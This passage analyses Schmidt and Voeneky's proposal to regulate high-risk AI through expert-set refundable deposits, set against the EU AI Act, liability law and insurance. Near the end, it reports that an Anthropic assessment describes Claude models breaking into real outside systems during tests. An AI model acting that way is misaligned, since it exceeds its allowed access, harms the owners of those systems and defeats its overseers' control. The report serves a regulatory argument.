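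This is one of their weaker points, because regulatory law normally states only a maximum. Their concern about the member states was better founded. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and set rules on violations. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, Germany missed the deadline because its government had collapsed at the end of 2024.

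The draft also let authorities allow a system onto the market before it had been assessed, for exceptional reasons including "the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets". Schmidt and Voeneky marked that reason with an indignant "(sic!)". The Act still includes it, but the permission is temporary and the provider must complete the assessment. An authority might use this exception to let a grid operator install a new defence during a cyberattack, which seems reasonable.

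### Who pays for the damage?

The draft AI Act contained no relevant liability rules, and Schmidt and Voeneky doubted that it could sufficiently reduce the major risks of high-risk AI without them. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to fill this gap, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

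The EU did adopt a new product liability directive in 2024. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided it is likely.

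This answers much of the criticism, but the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination alone, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so a woman whom a hiring program rejects because of her sex cannot claim under it. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules this out. That defence could matter a great deal for new AI systems whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully predict.

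The directive also leaves the bankruptcy problem unsolved. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may set up compensation schemes for the victims, preferably without public money, but they do not have to. The directive also does not require companies to pay anything in advance.

### What the Act covers, and how it can change

In 2022 Schmidt and Voeneky left open whether high-risk AI should include self-driving cars, planes, drones and ships, brain–computer interfaces and financial trading systems. The draft Act's list of uses named none of these. The adopted Act leaves most of the rules for vehicles, aircraft and ships to the laws for those sectors, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. A brain implant that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk if it is an AI system or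 contains AI as a safety component.

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems still does not include trading systems. Schmidt and Voeneky point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large order set off automated selling that cut the value of US shares by nearly $1 trillion for several minutes. EU financial law already requires firms to test their trading algorithms and set limits on them, and the AI Act adds little to these rules.

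Schmidt and Voeneky thought the draft promised some flexibility because the Commission could amend the list of high-risk uses. In a footnote to the German version of their text, they worried that such flexibility may reduce democratic legitimacy, and they left open whether the gain justifies the loss. The concern fits Voeneky's older view that parliament should make the important decisions.

Voeneky later called for more flexible rules. In November 2023, in the University of Freiburg's *Containing the risks of new technologies without hampering innovation*, she welcomed the EU's initiative but said the draft was not yet sufficiently "proportionate and also adaptive". In April 2025, after the EU had adopted the law, she gave a talk in Dubrovnik. Its abstract, in the University of Freiburg's *Workshops, Presentations and Lecture Series*, refers to "loopholes" in the Act and raises the question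 of whether other regulatory approaches should be used to reduce certain risks. It also stresses the difficulty of regulating technology in a union whose members have such different interests. Voeneky (2025), in *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, connects the Act with a need for adaptive international rules. The University of Southern Denmark's Center for Law, AI & Robotics (CLAIR) announced a talk there on the same theme, *Pitfalls and Regulatory Gaps in EU and International AI Governance*.

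In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers argues more specifically that the Act uses closed, predefined risk categories and lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits. A listed use triggers heavy duties even if a particular system does far more good than harm, while a dangerous use that nobody foresaw triggers few. The point about listed uses needs some qualification, because providers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, and the Commission must consider benefits when it changes the list. But nobody weighs an individual system's benefits against its risks, which Voeneky's human rights approach would require.

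Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, criticises the Act's review process as slow and too dependent on the Commission's discretion. He is only partly right. The Commission has to review the list every year. Under Article 7 it *may* then add a use, but only within the eight areas already on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months, which partly addresses the worry in the footnote. Adding a new area takes an ordinary change in the law, and the Commission does not have to report on whether one is needed until August 2028, and then every four years. Schrepel's complaint about speed is therefore justified for trading systems, which fit none of the eight areas. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*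 (2024) adds that voluntary codes and technical standards also give the Act flexibility, and that predictable law has value too.

The biggest change since the draft is the addition of separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since August 2026.

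These rules deal with superhuman AI better than anything in the draft. Schmidt and Voeneky had suggested that the draft's duty of human oversight could be read as forbidding companies to aim for superhuman AI. That reading was strained, since the duty applied only to high-risk systems and required that people be able to oversee them, not that the systems be less intelligent than people. The adopted Act, however, largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own research may have few duties. The Council of Europe's treaty leaves much the same gap.

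## How would adaptive regulation of high-risk AI work?

Banks must keep capital in reserve in case their loans and investments go bad. Schmidt and Voeneky propose a similar requirement for AI. Before selling a high-risk AI product or service, a company would pay a deposit, which they call *regulatory capital*, into a fund. The fund would return the deposit if there was no damage. They call the scheme *adaptive regulation* because experts would set the deposit for each product and revise it over time.

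### From classification to repayment

The scheme has seven elements, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a company wants to sell self-driving taxis.

A law would list the kinds of AI product that count as high-risk at first sight. If self-driving cars were on the list, a commission of independent experts would evaluate a particular self-driving taxi, using data on it or on similar products and possible future scenarios. For a completely new product, the experts would propose test cases to produce the missing data.

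Schmidt and Voeneky say lawmakers would define "high-risk" products after hearing from companies, developers and researchers. Lawmakers would base the definition on the damage a product could do, and should include only the most evident cases. This is their reply to critics who might object that the category is vague, so regulators will include too much. Including only evident cases would keep the list short, but a new kind of product might do a lot of damage before anyone thought of listing it.

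If the commission confirmed that the taxi was high-risk, it would write loss scenarios and estimate how likely each was. One scenario might be a single fatal crash, and another a faulty software update that makes a thousand taxis fail on the same morning. The commission would set the regulatory capital based on these scenarios and the company's finances. It would also decide how to measure any later damage.

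The company would then pay the money into the fund and get it back after a reasonable time, such as five to ten years, if the taxis had caused no damage. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because any large fleet will have some crashes in ten years. Elsewhere Schmidt and Voeneky write that the company should get its money back once the product has proved to be low-risk, which is more workable.

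They also consider the complaint that careful companies would pay for reckless ones. To avoid this, they propose a separate reserve for each company. The fund would compensate victims from the reserve of the company that caused the damage, and that company would have to pay any damages beyond that reserve. If lawmakers instead made the whole fund liable for every accident, the state would have to guarantee the safe companies their money back.

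While the taxis were on the road, the company would have to collect data on how they performed. Most companies believe their products are safe, and they could use the data to prove it and ask for a smaller deposit. The company would also need a test mechanism, such as a set of traffic situations that the taxi must handle well enough to meet the commission's benchmark. The company could not sell the taxi without this mechanism, so the requirement comes close to a permit.

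Finally, the commission would re-evaluate the product regularly and could change the deposit each time. Schmidt and Vöneky suggest doing this "possibly every year" in the English text, but every year in the German version.

The regular review is also their answer to people who say it is too early to regulate AI. They warn that it can seem too early to regulate until it is too late. Lawmakers would fix only the core of the scheme, and the commission could adjust the details without waiting for a new law. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* also recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators know little about them at first, the technologies keep changing and may bring extreme harms or benefits, and people react to the rules themselves.

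### Who would decide, and could a treaty do it?

The commission would have a lot of power, so Schmidt and Voeneky want parliament to pass the rules on how many members it has, who appoints them, which sciences they represent and how they reach decisions. They think this would prevent rule by experts. Germany already has such bodies, including ethics committees that take part in approving drug trials and a central committee on biological safety that evaluates the risks of genetically modified organisms.

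Schmidt and Voeneky see no reason why a government should find it harder to recruit enough independent experts for AI than for medicine. They would use transparency rules to keep people with close ties to a company off the commission, or at least out of decisions about that company, and they would appoint members from several disciplines. But many drug experts work in public hospitals and universities, while much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that sell it. So even if transparency rules expose conflicts of interest, a government could still have too few independent experts to appoint.

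A treaty could set up the commission internationally. The commission would publish its decisions, and states with the same attitude to risk could apply them directly. Other states could rely on the same expert findings but adapt the decisions to the level of risk they accept. A country with an ageing population and poor public transport, for example, might accept more risk from self-driving cars to have them sooner. It could lower its permit requirements and rely on the deposit to compensate victims. States would not need a democratic constitution to take part, so in principle China could join.

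Schmidt and Voeneky defend these differences by citing a ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the country's exit from nuclear power. The court held that parliament could reassess the technology after the Fukushima accident in Japan because the public now saw it differently, even though the accident had not made German reactors more dangerous.

Trading weaker safety rules for a deposit is hard to reconcile with Voeneky's argument that states must protect life, since compensation can't restore a lost life. In the German version, Schmidt and Vöneky limit the trade by applying Voeneky's human standard to cars, so an AI driver must be at least as good as a human one.

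### Why a company ignores the worst losses

To decide how large the deposit should be, Schmidt and Voeneky start from the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. A company that cares only about its own expected wealth will therefore ignore the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their chapter. A company has assets of 100 and can invest in product A or product B. Product A gains 10 if it goes well and loses 150 if it goes wrong. Product B gains 20 or loses 1,000. Each has a 2% chance of going wrong, and the company values every euro equally.

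| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's wealth if all goes well | 110 | 120 |
| Damage beyond its assets if it goes wrong | 50 | 900 |
| Expected wealth without regulation | 107.8 | 117.6 |
| Charge | 1 | 18 |
| Expected wealth after the charge | 106.8 | 99.6 |

Without regulation, the company sees a 98% chance of ending with 110 or 120 and a 2% chance of ending with nothing, so it chooses B. It would still choose B if the possible loss were a million, because the victims or the public would bear the rest.

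The remedy is to charge the company in advance for the losses it would leave to others. The formula is:

regulatory capital = (g / c) × P(w₁ < 0) × ES

Here w₁ is the company's final wealth, so P(w₁ < 0) is the probability that it goes bankrupt. ES, the expected shortfall, is the average loss beyond its assets if that happens. The letter g stands for what each euro of uncovered loss costs the public, and c for what it costs the company to give up a euro now. If g and c are equal, the charge is the probability of bankruptcy times the expected shortfall. That is 2% of 50, or 1, for product A and 2% of 900, or 18, for product B. If the company pays the charge out of other money, A is now the better choice.

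Schmidt and Voeneky took the formula from *Measuring Systemic Risk*, in which Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) asked how a government should charge banks whose debts it guarantees. The full formula also charges each bank for its expected contribution to a general financial crisis. Schmidt and Voeneky leave that part out for simplicity, but it may matter a great deal for AI, because many products run on the same few models and one flaw could hit many companies at once.

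The formula affects start-ups most. A company with assets of 1,000 could pay for the worst damage product B can do, so its charge would be zero, while the company with assets of 100 pays 18 for the same product. This makes economic sense, since only the smaller company would leave victims unpaid. But it strengthens the objection that start-ups can't afford the deposit. Schmidt and Voeneky reply that start-ups often live on investors' money for years, that investors will accept a deposit they expect to get back, and that having to pay it will make investors look harder at risks the founders play down. A state could also support a product it considers important, as Germany did when it bought a stake in the vaccine developer CureVac in 2020. The reply would work for a deposit of 18, but probably not for one several times the company's assets.

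### Does a refundable deposit do the same job?

A difficulty with using this formula for a deposit is that Acharya and colleagues derived it for a tax, which a bank does not get back. They even advise governments to keep charging the tax when the fund has more money than it needs, because the tax would otherwise stop influencing the banks' choices.

A company that pays a deposit of 18 for product B loses it only if the product goes wrong. Ignoring interest, the deposit's expected cost is 2% of 18, or 0.36. The company's expected wealth is then 117.24 with B and 107.78 with A, so it chooses B again.

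The deposit does cost the company something while the fund holds it. If the company could have earned 10% a year on the money and the fund pays no interest, a ten-year wait would make the deposit for B cost about 11 in today's money, just enough to make A the better choice. With a five-year wait, B would still be better. So the incentive depends heavily on the repayment date and on interest, neither of which appears in the formula.

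The deposit would also pay for very little of the damage, although Schmidt and Voeneky write that it would ensure compensation for all of it. If product B goes wrong, it leaves 900 unpaid and the fund holds 18, or 2% of that amount. In general, if the deposit equals the probability of a disaster times the shortfall, it covers a share of the shortfall equal to that probability, so the fund can pay a smaller share for rarer disasters.

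A government could solve both problems by demanding a deposit of 900. Victims would be fully compensated, and a 2% chance of losing 900 would cost the company 18 on average, which is the right incentive. But 900 is nine times what the company owns. Alternatively, the government could keep the payment at 18, never return it and pool the money. Fifty such companies would pay in 900, enough for the one disaster they would cause on average. That would mean giving up the refund and the separate reserves, which Schmidt and Voeneky use to answer the companies' objections.

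### When the experts disagree

Members of the commission will often disagree about the probabilities. Schmidt and Voeneky prefer to handle this with credibility theory, a method that insurers use to combine estimates from different sources. If the commission used only the most pessimistic or the most optimistic estimate, a single expert could manipulate the result.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster for product B at 2%, which gives a deposit of 18, and another puts it at 5%, which gives 45. The commission calculates the variance of each expert's past estimates, a measure of how much they scatter. The first expert's weight is the second expert's variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the second expert's variance is three times the first's, the first expert gets a weight of three quarters and the second gets one quarter. The deposit is then 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 45, or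 24.75.

This works well if the experts have long records and tend to be right on average. But an expert who always underestimates the danger by the same amount would get a lot of weight, because their record is steady. For rare disasters there may be no useful record, since an expert who put the yearly risk at 1% and one who put it at 0.01% will probably both see no disaster for decades.

### Would insurance do better?

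Schmidt and Voeneky reject the alternative of requiring companies to buy insurance because it would depend on insurers being willing to sell it. Insurers have little data on new AI products and can hardly spread a risk when the harm is very unlikely, very large and of unclear probability. They also add their own costs and profit to the price. Germany's law on genetic engineering provided for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the decree needed to introduce it. The annex on environmental liability in Antarctica, which Voeneky helped negotiate, also includes an insurance duty, and this has been a major obstacle to its ratification.

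Recent work supports much of this for large disasters. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that a risk should meet to be insurable, including that insurers can assess its probability and severity and that the maximum loss is limited. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, while risks beyond that, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable. The AI company Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

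The evidence on smaller losses is more mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. But in August 2026, Jergler reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. A month later, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposed four government measures to build up an American market for AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI.

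So Schmidt and Voeneky were right not to rely on a market that may disappear. But their fund does not solve the problem of size. If the whole insurance industry can't pay for a disaster, one company's deposit can't either. Where insurance is available, it gives victims more for the same money. Acharya and colleagues describe the first part of their charge, in the simplest case, as an actuarially fair insurance premium, one equal to the expected loss. An insurer that collected 18 for product B, plus its own costs, would owe the full 900 if the product went wrong. A sensible law might let companies choose between insurance and a deposit, and require a deposit where nobody will insure them.

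### Unknown odds, extinction and harm before sale

The formula needs a probability, but Voeneky's definition of risk includes events whose probability nobody can estimate. Schmidt and Voeneky suggest two mathematical tools for such events. One is extreme value theory, which uses moderately bad events to estimate how often much worse ones will occur. Engineers can use it to plan for floods because they have records of many smaller floods. A new AI system may have no such history, or may fail in a completely new way.

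The other tool uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If experts can say only that product B has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of disaster, the deposit could be anything from 0.9 to 90. The product would not be worth selling with a deposit of 90, while the company would barely notice one of 0.9. The commission can't determine the right amount mathematically, so the decision depends on how cautious a society wants to be. By Voeneky's own standards, parliament should make that decision, and the commission should not hide it inside a calculation.

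Schmidt and Voeneky also apply the model to superhuman AI. They treat it as an extreme version of product B, with benefits and losses both beyond any scale, and conclude that companies will try to build it whatever the danger. In the German version, Schmidt and Vöneky stress that ignoring the danger can even be rational for a company. The model treats extinction as no worse for the owners than bankruptcy, although they would die too. This is a good argument for regulation, but not for a deposit. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate, and before it, any charge in proportion to the loss would be more than a company could pay. The formula would therefore amount to a ban, and it would be clearer to pass an explicit one. Schmidt and Voeneky call for guidance on controlling the development of such systems but do not say what it should contain.

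A ban on sales would also come too late if the danger arose in the laboratory. The scheme explicitly requires the deposit before market entry, not during research and development. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An AI system can therefore do harm before the scheme requires a deposit. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a deposit before dangerous tests or large training runs, but they would have to justify it as a proportionate limit on the freedom of research.

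### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision are also high-risk AI products. Schmidt and Voeneky favour banning them but think the states that make them are unlikely to agree to a meaningful treaty, so they offer the fund as a fallback. They fear that a state might not even have to pay compensation if its autonomous weapon unlawfully killed civilians, because of gaps in the laws of war, international criminal law and the rules on state responsibility.

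Schmidt and Voeneky support a compensation scheme because, without a ban on autonomous weapons, victims would otherwise have nothing. They therefore reject the objection that a scheme would make these weapons look acceptable and so weaken the case for a ban. That is a fair reply, but the scheme would need changes. A weapon does damage when it works as intended, so the fund would have to pay only for unlawful harm, and somebody would have to decide what was unlawful, often during a war. The buyers are also governments, and a government that refuses to give up autonomous weapons has little reason to make its own arms companies pay a deposit for them.
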